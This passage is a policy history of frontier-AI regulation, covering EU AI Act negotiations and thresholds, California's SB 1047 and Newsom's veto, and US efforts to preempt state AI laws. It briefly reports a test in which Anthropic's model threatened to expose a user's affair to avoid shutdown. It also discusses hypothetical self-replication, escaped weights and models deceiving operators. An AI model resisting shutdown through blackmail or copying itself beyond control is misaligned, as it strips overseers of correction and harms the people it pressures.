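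Aleph Alpha, of Heidelberg, announced a funding round of more than $500 million in early November 2023, as the negotiations stalled. The investors included the large German companies SAP and Bosch. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, also opposed binding rules for foundation models.

AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November, warning that a law that left out foundation models would be a historic failure. An association of small European digital companies asked for duties on the largest models, because its members would otherwise have to answer for technology they had not built. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence in Brussels, appealed to legislators as the final talks approached. In *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023), it blamed the three governments' change of course on intense lobbying by Google, OpenAI and Microsoft,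 whose chief executives had travelled to Europe to meet commissioners and heads of state. The law firm Taylor Wessing attributed the change to pressure from domestic AI companies. Both explanations could be right, since the American and European companies wanted much the same thing.

### What the lobbying counts measure

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) uses internal documents and meeting data to argue that large technology companies had privileged access during the final negotiations. By the group's count, 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests, as were 66% of those held by members of Parliament. The share for Parliament had been 56% in 2019–22, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. PYMNTS reports an earlier count of at least 565 meetings on the Act between members of Parliament and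 business interests.

Such counts include only the meetings that politicians and officials disclose. Until November 2023 Parliament required disclosure only from members in leading roles on a law, so the lists were incomplete, and the rise from 56% to 66% may partly reflect who was reporting. "Corporate interests" covers small European firms and trade associations as well as Google. A disclosed meeting also reveals little about what the visitor asked for. The most important omission for November is lobbying of national governments, where the opposition came from, because the counts cover only Parliament and the Commission.

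A document that the Corporate Europe Observatory obtained shows that Meta sent EU governments 134 pages of detailed amendments to the Act. This proves that the company tried to rewrite the law through the Council, but not that it succeeded. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, cites the Observatory's 2021 estimate that technology companies spent more than €97 million a year on lobbying the EU, but that figure covers all digital laws, not just the AI Act.

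### From 28 November to the final text

Spain's compromise of 28 November kept two tiers and, in its own words, contained "only very limited obligations". The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, was stricter on the largest models and more lenient on the rest.

| | 28 November | 6 December | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
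| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Creates a presumption of significant market impact | Not in the classification article | One factor when the Commission designates a model |
| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk | Models with systemic risk |
| Duty to carry out adversarial testing | None | Models with systemic risk | Models with systemic risk |
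| Self-replication | Not mentioned | In a recital | In recital 110 |

The lower threshold is surprising after a month in which three large governments had been demanding less regulation. At 10^26, the figure in Biden's order, no model then on the market would have qualified on computing power alone. At 10^25, GPT-4 probably did. Mistral's published model, with about 7 billion parameters, was far below either figure. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter and token, it would have reached the lower threshold only with

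10^25 ÷ (6 × 7 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^14 tokens,

or about 240 trillion, some 16 times as many as in the Commission-style calculation for a model of 400 billion parameters. The change cost Mistral nothing at the time. Dropping the test based on business users may have helped it, because a small model could no longer qualify automatically by being popular. The drafts do not record who asked for which change, but the result gave Parliament binding duties for the largest developers and gave France and Germany light duties for the companies they wanted to protect.

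Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December, after three days of talks. Emmanuel Macron complained a few days later that Europe was going to regulate things it would no longer produce or invent. National ambassadors, including France's, nevertheless approved the deal unanimously on 2 February 2024. On 26 February Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which angered members of Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would protect a European rival to the large American companies. Parliament passed the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council gave its final approval in May.

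### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", through the products and companies that depend on the model. The draft of 6 December required the impact to come from the model's reach *and* from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The final wording, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, replaced "and" with "or", so a dangerous model with few users can qualify.

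The definition fits a loss of control less well when the model is still inside the developer's laboratory. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and a model that nobody outside the company uses has no value chain through which harm could spread. But the duty to assess risks includes those arising from a model's "development", a word that negotiators added between 28 November and 6 December.

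The 10^25 presumption in Article 51 remains in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model at the threshold at tens of millions of euros, based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. That is several times the bare rental cost of the chips at 2026 prices. The Commission also noted that only a handful of companies were then developing models with systemic risk. The number of such companies was bound to grow as computing became cheaper, unless the Commission raised the threshold.

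### The duties in Article 55

*Article 55* requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- track and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

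Unlike Biden's order, Article 55 requires providers to run tests and reduce the risks the tests reveal. But providers do not need a licence or the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The article does not specify how much risk may remain, and it lets providers rely on the code of practice.

The reporting duty may also miss a loss of control that causes no harm. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model copied itself onto another company's server and staff deleted the copy before it did any harm, the event might not qualify, even though it would be a valuable warning to regulators.

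### The open-source exemption

Providers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must license the model so that others can use, change and pass it on, and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. The other two duties, which copyright holders had lobbied hard for, apply to open models as well.

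The exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk. Supporters of open models argue that publication lets outsiders find faults and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. Safety advocates reply that anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, and that a developer cannot recall the copies. Legislators accepted the first argument for most models and the second for the most capable. In July 2024, nine days before the Act entered into force, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which it had trained with nearly four times the Act's computation threshold for systemic risk.

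### Recital 110 on control and self-replication

The Act comes closest to addressing existential risk in the European Commission's *Recital 110*. The risks it lists include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, bias and disinformation, so both safety advocates and critics focused on present harms could find their concerns there.

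The recital credits "international approaches", which can be identified from its wording. The phrase about control comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at the British AI summit on 1 November 2023. The passage on self-replication follows the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments had published two days earlier. That code resembles the voluntary commitments the American companies had made in July. Self-replication, which testers had looked for in GPT-4, thus became a recognised category of risk in European law within a year, through documents that the companies had accepted.

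Courts and officials use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital cannot create a duty on its own. Recital 110 makes it hard for a provider to argue that loss of control falls outside "systemic risk", yet it does not specify what the provider must test. The largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The Act does not contain the word "extinction", which von der Leyen had used in September.

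## California's SB 1047 and the split in the industry, 2024

In February 2024, while European governments were approving the final text of the AI Act, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill aimed at the same small group of models. Wiener wanted developers to test the largest models for the ability to cause a catastrophe, and to hold back any that posed an unreasonable risk. Biden's executive order required companies to report their safety tests but not to run any, and Schumer's group of senators did not propose such a requirement. SB 1047 was the first bill of its kind to reach someone who could sign it into law.

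California could attempt this because so much of the industry was there. Governor Gavin Newsom said the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Wiener argued that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving to Texas. Michigan Public (2024) reported that people saw the bill as a possible blueprint for national law, which gave companies and campaigners across the country a reason to fight over it.

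The bill had three sponsors, which in Sacramento means outside groups that promote a bill and often help write it. They were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power.

The bill did not mention extinction. But in June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened their analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), with a letter from AI company employees about a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". They called the bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of that risk. In August, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, described the bill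 as protection against cyberattacks, weapons and automated crime.

### Covered models and critical harm

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order, and computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. No publicly known model met both conditions in 2024.

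The cost condition would have mattered more as chips became cheaper. On the European Commission's assumptions about speed, 10^26 operations take about 56 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. A model of that size would have escaped the bill if an hour cost less than

$100,000,000 ÷ (5.6 × 10^7) ≈ $1.79.

From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million.

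The bill defined "critical harm" as any of the following, if a covered model caused it or materially enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, resulting in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
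- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The third item covered loss of control, but also cases where an operator deliberately left a dangerous system unsupervised. The definition excluded harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so harm from a chatbot repeating a chemistry textbook would not have counted.

### The developer's duties

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy and give the state's attorney general the full version on request.

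After training, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. SB 1047 therefore covered models that cause trouble before release, a danger the AI Act handles poorly. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including the "escape" of model weights if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The AI Act requires a report only after harm has occurred.

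The bill would have let developers decide for themselves whether a risk was reasonable, and the state could have challenged that decision in court. It would not have required the licence that Sam Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023.

### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only if legislators accepted a long list of changes. It mainly objected to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state seek large penalties for an inadequate safety protocol even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy had taken months to write and still proved ambiguous when the company first applied it to a product. It wanted the state to require companies to publish a protocol and tell the truth about it, but to let them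 decide what it contained. If a catastrophe followed, a poor protocol would count in court against the company that wrote it.

However, liability is a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes. No court could award damages after human extinction, and even a large company might be unable to pay them after a disaster that killed thousands of people. Anthropic partly allowed for this by accepting that the state could act against an imminent catastrophic risk.

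Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's changes in mid-August. The table compares the final text with the versions of June and July.

| Provision | June and July | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training) that makes someone the developer of a new covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, and a cost above $10 million |
| Standard the developer must meet | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid it |
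| Annual declaration of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | Signed, with no criminal penalty |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | No division; an existing agency sets thresholds and audit rules, with a board that approves the thresholds |
| Audits | Auditor's certificate required before release, from 2028 | Annual independent audit, from 2026, with a redacted report published |
| Penalties | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
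| Deletion of a model by court order | Listed as a remedy | Not listed |

The definition of critical harm kept its catch-all last item, which Anthropic had wanted removed. The shutdown requirement also survived, but it applied only to models and copies that the developer controlled. The final text required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill's protection for whistleblowers had expanded since June, and the August amendments kept the expansion. Employees could go to the attorney general or the labour commissioner about a model they reasonably believed to be dangerous, even if their employer had broken no law. Contractors had the same protection. Anthropic had asked legislators to exclude contractors because it thought the clause might cover companies that supplied food.

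Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. That was true of most penalties, but the state could still ask a court to order a company to comply before anyone was hurt. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. Courts could also award damages.

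In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It described the bill as about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed, and warned that serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away. The policy chief of the Center for Humane Technology, which also wants AI regulated, thought the bill's scope too narrow and its accountability measures "too performative" for the burden they imposed, according to Pluribus News.

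### The coalitions

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led investors' campaign against the bill. It wanted the law to punish people who misuse AI and leave model development alone. Andrew Ng made the same case by comparing a model to an electric motor, which can power a blender or guide a bomb. He thought it made more sense to regulate the blender and the bomb than the motor. Anthropic gave the best reply in its July letter, arguing that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help, and so has a duty to try.

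ThePrint reported that Meta thought the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate instead. OpenAI had a reasonable point about expertise, because the people who know most about biological weapons and foreign hackers work for federal agencies. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, and that Congress was not going to act. Google also objected, and *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they duplicated federal work, although in August 2024 no federal statute required any company to test a model.

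Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work on image recognition helped start the current wave of AI, argued that the bill would punish developers for what others did with their models and deprive universities of open models. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, World Labs, but her concern for academic research was common at universities that could not afford to train large models themselves.

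Opposition from Democrats in Congress probably hurt Wiener most. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and eight California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto it. Some opponents objected to the bill's focus on catastrophe. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* quotes critics who said the bill was "largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks like misinformation, discrimination" and deepfakes. These critics wanted more regulation of AI, but they were asking for the same veto as venture capitalists who wanted less.

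Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Hinton said the risks called for "legislation with real teeth". Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, also supported it, though he described this as a "tough call". The Service Employees International Union's California council backed it too. In September more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked Newsom to sign, so the industry was divided within companies as well as between them.

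Supporters had financial interests as well. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and might have gained from mandatory audits. After critics pointed this out in July, he said he would give up his stake.

### Jail, open models and start-ups

Opponents warned that developers could go to jail. This had some basis until August, because the bill required companies to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake about a model would not have qualified. But early versions also let developers claim an exemption by certifying, before training a model, that it would not come close to having a hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since a developer has to train a model to test it. The Assembly committee agreed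 and removed the exemption in June. The final bill had no criminal penalties.

The claim that the bill would end open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, was exaggerated but had some basis. The bill would not have required developers to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model from an American company at the time, was trained with less than half the computing power of the bill's threshold. A future open model above the threshold would have raised a harder problem, because its developer would have had to take reasonable care over what modified copies could do.

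Modification is cheap. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared the roughly 200,000 tokens with which fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour with the 13 trillion tokens that leaked documents gave for GPT-4's original training. That is

13,000,000,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 65 million

times as many. If a very capable model knew how to make a biological weapon and only its safeguards kept it from explaining how, publishing the weights would probably have been illegal. Supporters wanted that result. For developers of open models, it meant that the best models might stay closed.

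The August amendments made this part of the bill confusing. Read literally, the final definition of a "derivative" includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning costs more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap modifications that worried safety advocates most. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might still have applied the bill to those copies through the duties attached to the original model.

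The claim about start-ups was the weakest of the three. Wiener pointed out that the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training a model or $10 million on fine-tuning one (West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill*, 2024). A start-up that built an app on someone else's model had no duties under the bill. The bill also protected such companies by voiding contracts that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers. Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly if Meta had stopped releasing models they used for free.

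### The votes and the polls

The state Senate passed an early version on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August by an official count of 48 to 16, and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* names the 48 supporters. Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 to 9 that evening, the minimum needed to pass a bill in the 80-seat chamber, but members can add their votes after the result is clear, and Senator Scott Wiener's office soon announced 49 to 15. The Senate approved the amended bill the next day. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Wiener's office, gives the vote as 29 to 9, though later records give 30 in favour. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine, even though the amendments had removed much of what companies disliked.

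Both sides commissioned polls, and the answers depended on the wording. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked Californians about a bill that would require safety tests and make developers liable if they failed to take appropriate precautions and their models caused catastrophic harm. In late August, 70% supported it and 13% opposed it. A poll for the Center for AI Safety's political arm found 77% in favour of requiring companies to test models for safety risks. The California Chamber of Commerce told respondents that start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

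The Chamber's question was misleading, since the bill would have applied to hardly any start-ups. The sponsors' questions were fairer but described a popular idea, and most respondents probably knew little about the legislation. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's political arm claimed that "the vast majority of Californians support this bill", but the polls show only that most Californians like the idea of safety tests.

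### Newsom's argument about size

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that the state should leave the subject to Washington. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the public could gain a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting.

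Newsom was right that size is an imperfect guide to danger. Biden's order had a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, and SB 1047 had nothing comparable. Three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3. The company said the final training run cost under $6 million, and by the usual approximation the run took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the bill's threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests, and SB 1047 would not have covered either DeepSeek model.

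But Newsom's remedy does not follow from this. As the newsletter thezvi pointed out, if small models are dangerous, a law should cover more developers, including the start-ups that the bill's opponents wanted to protect. Large developers also tend to reach a new capability first, so testing their models would at least have shown the state what smaller ones might do a year or two later. The bill let officials revise the number of operations every year, though Newsom complained that it was too rigid. Its rigid part was the $100 million minimum, which protected small companies.

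His point about high-risk settings resembles the argument France, Germany and Italy had made in Brussels, and it has the same weakness. A model could deceive its operators, or a foreign government could steal it, before the developer sold it to anyone.

Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. That is a reasonable demand, but the bill dealt with models that did not yet exist, so any evidence would have had to come from weaker ones. LeCun and Bengio had disagreed in 2023 about whether such evidence was enough, and Newsom's message includes support for both positions.

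Model size may not have been Newsom's main concern. Less than two weeks before the veto, he told a technology conference in San Francisco that he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers. KQED noted that he had signed an agreement with Nvidia in August, while the bill was before the Assembly. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify frontier models, but it relies on transparency and omits SB 1047's liability provisions and its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

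Newsom announced that several academics, including Li, one of the bill's best-known opponents, would lead a review of the risks of advanced models. Wiener said in a statement quoted by Legal Dive that the veto left the companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, but the bill had won 48 votes in the Assembly and would have needed 54. The legislature had not overridden a governor in more than 40 years.

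### Little Tech and the turn to Trump

On 5 July 2024, while the bill was still in committee, its leading opponents among investors, Andreessen and Horowitz, entered national politics with *The Little Tech Agenda*. "Little Tech" was their name for start-ups, as opposed to the large companies that they said used government to keep competitors out. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups and promised to back politicians of either party who supported start-ups. Andreessen had already made the charge of regulatory capture in arguments about AI, and the two men now used it to decide which candidates to support. The agenda also served their business, since Andreessen Horowitz makes its money when start-ups grow.

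On 16 July Marc Andreessen, who had endorsed Hillary Clinton in 2016, and Ben Horowitz said on their podcast that they would support Donald Trump. They gave three main reasons: the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency, its approach to AI, and a proposal to tax very rich people on unrealised investment gains. Their firm had raised more than $7 billion for cryptocurrency funds, so AI may not have been the decisive reason. Each gave $2.5 million to a super PAC supporting Trump. In October Horowitz said he would also donate to groups supporting his friend Kamala Harris, though he still preferred Trump's technology policies.

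Trump had already pledged in December 2023 to cancel Biden's order, and the Republican platform, adopted the day before the podcast, promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". The platform also accused the order of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, a complaint that fits the order's sections on discrimination better than those on reporting safety tests. The platform did not mention extinction or loss of control. J.D. Vance, whom Trump chose as his running mate that week, had worked in venture capital and shared the investors' suspicion of regulation. At a Senate hearing on 11 July, he had warned that safety rules requested by large AI companies might end up protecting those companies.

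Views on existential risk still did not follow party lines. Pelosi had helped to defeat SB 1047, while the bill had the support of Musk, who endorsed Trump on 13 July and spent more than $250 million on the election. But after Trump won in November, he filled the main AI posts with people from the investors' side of the SB 1047 debate. In December he named David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and made Sriram Krishnan, until recently a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI.

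## Washington, January 2025 to March 2026: the attempt to stop state AI laws

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office, but none of his stated reasons concerned AI. The order was one of 78 presidential actions revoked by the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which opens with complaints about diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism". Three days later Trump signed an order on AI alone that gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

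J.D. Vance explained the change in Paris on 11 February 2025, at a summit in the series that Britain had begun in 2023 to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told the leaders, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". According to the *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025), he also warned that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. He had made the same point in the Senate the previous July. His one concession, quoted in Hodges (2025), *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, was that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", but he did not say which should stay. More than 60 nations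 signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States did not, the Associated Press (2025) reported.

On 3 June the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But the centre kept most of the institute's work. It still tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, now with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" favours misuse over loss of control, because a tester can ask a model for help with a pathogen and grade the answer but cannot show in advance that a future system will escape its developer. The centre also gained the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary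 regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

Trump's advisers published their AI Action Plan on 23 July. Most of its more than 90 recommendations were about building data centres, exporting American technology and removing rules. But the plan conceded that developers poorly understand how their most advanced models work, and recommended research on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and control. It also recommended that the renamed centre evaluate frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It went further than Biden's requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA by adding customer checks, enforcement and data-sharing between suppliers about suspicious buyers. None of these recommendations placed a duty on the companies that develop AI.

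### The race with China

Trump's case against regulation relied heavily on competition with China. In November 2025 he wrote that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race", as CFO Dive reported. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for one of the industry's new super PACs, asked whether people would rather have the United States or China in control of the technology. People who make this argument expect AI to determine military and economic power. They think the Chinese Communist Party would use a lead in AI to surveil and censor people abroad as well as at home, and that the United States might never regain its lead if it lost it.

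The argument depends on the American lead being narrow enough for regulation to matter, which is plausible. DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to OpenAI's best public model in January 2025, and the research group Epoch AI later estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. If a licensing agency delayed each new American model by three months, the delay would use up nearly half of that lead. A duty to publish a safety plan would not delay any model, and a state law on deepfakes would have little effect on how fast anyone trains a frontier model. Competition with China is therefore a serious objection to licensing, or to the pause that the Future of Life Institute wanted in 2023, but a weak objection to most of the state laws Trump wanted to stop.

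China also regulates AI. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register a chatbot before offering it to the public. Officials mainly check for politically forbidden content, but companies still need approval before release, which no American law required. DeepSeek nearly caught up under these rules. Opponents of regulation can fairly answer that censorship rules do little to slow research, and that China did not legally require companies to test models for loss of control.

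The worry that China would not stop if the United States did is harder to answer. In May 2025 Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between the two countries can end in human extinction. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI began to slip out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. Safety advocates reply that a country gains nothing by being first to build a machine that nobody can control, so the two governments should negotiate. But the governments had no agreed way to check whether each was keeping such a deal.

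Trump's chip policy is hard to reconcile with his argument. On 8 December 2025, three days before he signed an order against state AI laws, he announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China. DeepSeek's founder had said that his company's main problem was American chip restrictions, not a shortage of money. David Sacks and Jensen Huang argue that selling chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. They may be right, but if the United States can sell China those chips without losing the race, a Californian disclosure rule is unlikely to make it lose.

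### The patchwork and the $600 billion

The other argument was that 50 states would produce 50 sets of rules. A company that sells hiring software nationwide might have to give applicants different notices in each state, and a start-up has fewer lawyers than Google to handle the differences. A large state such as California can also set policy for the rest of the country, because developers rarely make a separate model for one state. In testimony to the House judiciary committee, Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, cited several articles on the limits on a state's power beyond its borders, one of them published by Andreessen Horowitz.

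Estimates of the number of laws vary. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, used figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) reports that state legislators introduced 1,134 bills to regulate AI in 2025 and enacted 131. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) gives the same conference's count of about 100 measures in 38 states. The Transparency Coalition, which favours regulation, counted just over 70 new laws.

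A count of laws does not measure their burden, and most bills never become law. CCIA's table lists 12 AI laws enacted in Texas, 10 each in North Dakota and Utah, and three in California. Its data were last updated on 10 July 2025, before California and New York had enacted any law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, so the patchwork it shows consisted of laws on other subjects. According to the Transparency Coalition, the most pressing issues for state legislators that year were deepfakes and chatbot safety.

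CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 has two parts. The smaller is cheaper contracts. CCIA assumes that AI makes workers 15% more productive and that uniform rules would raise adoption among federal contractors by 20%, which on $1.3 trillion of professional services gives

$1.3 trillion × 0.15 × 0.20 = $39 billion.

The rest is tax revenue. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. CCIA spreads that gain over ten years, which adds up to $3,244 billion of extra output, and multiplies by the average federal share of GDP:

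$3,244 billion × 0.173 ≈ $561 billion.

But Penn Wharton projected the effect of AI as a whole, and CCIA credits all of it to preemption. CCIA's calculation is right only if AI would add nothing to GDP before 2036 with the state laws in place. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, writes that fragmented rules would push most of the benefits beyond the ten-year window, but he does not estimate how much the state laws would slow adoption. If those laws held back a tenth of the gain, the lost revenue would be $56 billion.

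Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (Wagener, 2025) had used a Goldman Sachs growth forecast to estimate a saving of up to $269 billion. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller, 2026) used Penn Wharton's projections to estimate that AI might reduce federal debt by about $435 billion by 2035. Debt and revenue are different measures, but it is odd for the estimated benefit of overriding state laws to exceed that of AI as a whole.

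### How the moratorium lost, 99 to 1

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to Trump's budget bill that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. A budget bill was attractive because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. But Senate rules require every provision in such a bill to affect spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz, who chaired the commerce committee, tied the moratorium to federal money. States that regulated AI would have risked losing funds for AI infrastructure and broadband (Route Fifty, *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, 2025).

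The clause was the top priority for large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also supported it. According to Inside Privacy, the clause's opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

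On 5 June Dario Amodei argued in the *New York Times* that a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was "far too blunt an instrument". He expected AI to change the world fundamentally within two years, and described a test in which Anthropic's model threatened to expose a user's affair to avoid being shut down. He wanted a federal transparency standard, which could then replace the state laws. Anthropic had already published safety policies of the kind he wanted Congress to require, so the standard would have required little change at his company.

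Opponents on the right made other arguments. Steve Bannon campaigned against the clause on his podcast. Josh Hawley said states should be free to try different approaches, and offered to work on an amendment to remove the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had voted for the bill in the House, then said she had not known the moratorium was in it. She threatened to vote no when the bill came back, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025). The House had passed the bill by a single vote, so her threat was serious.

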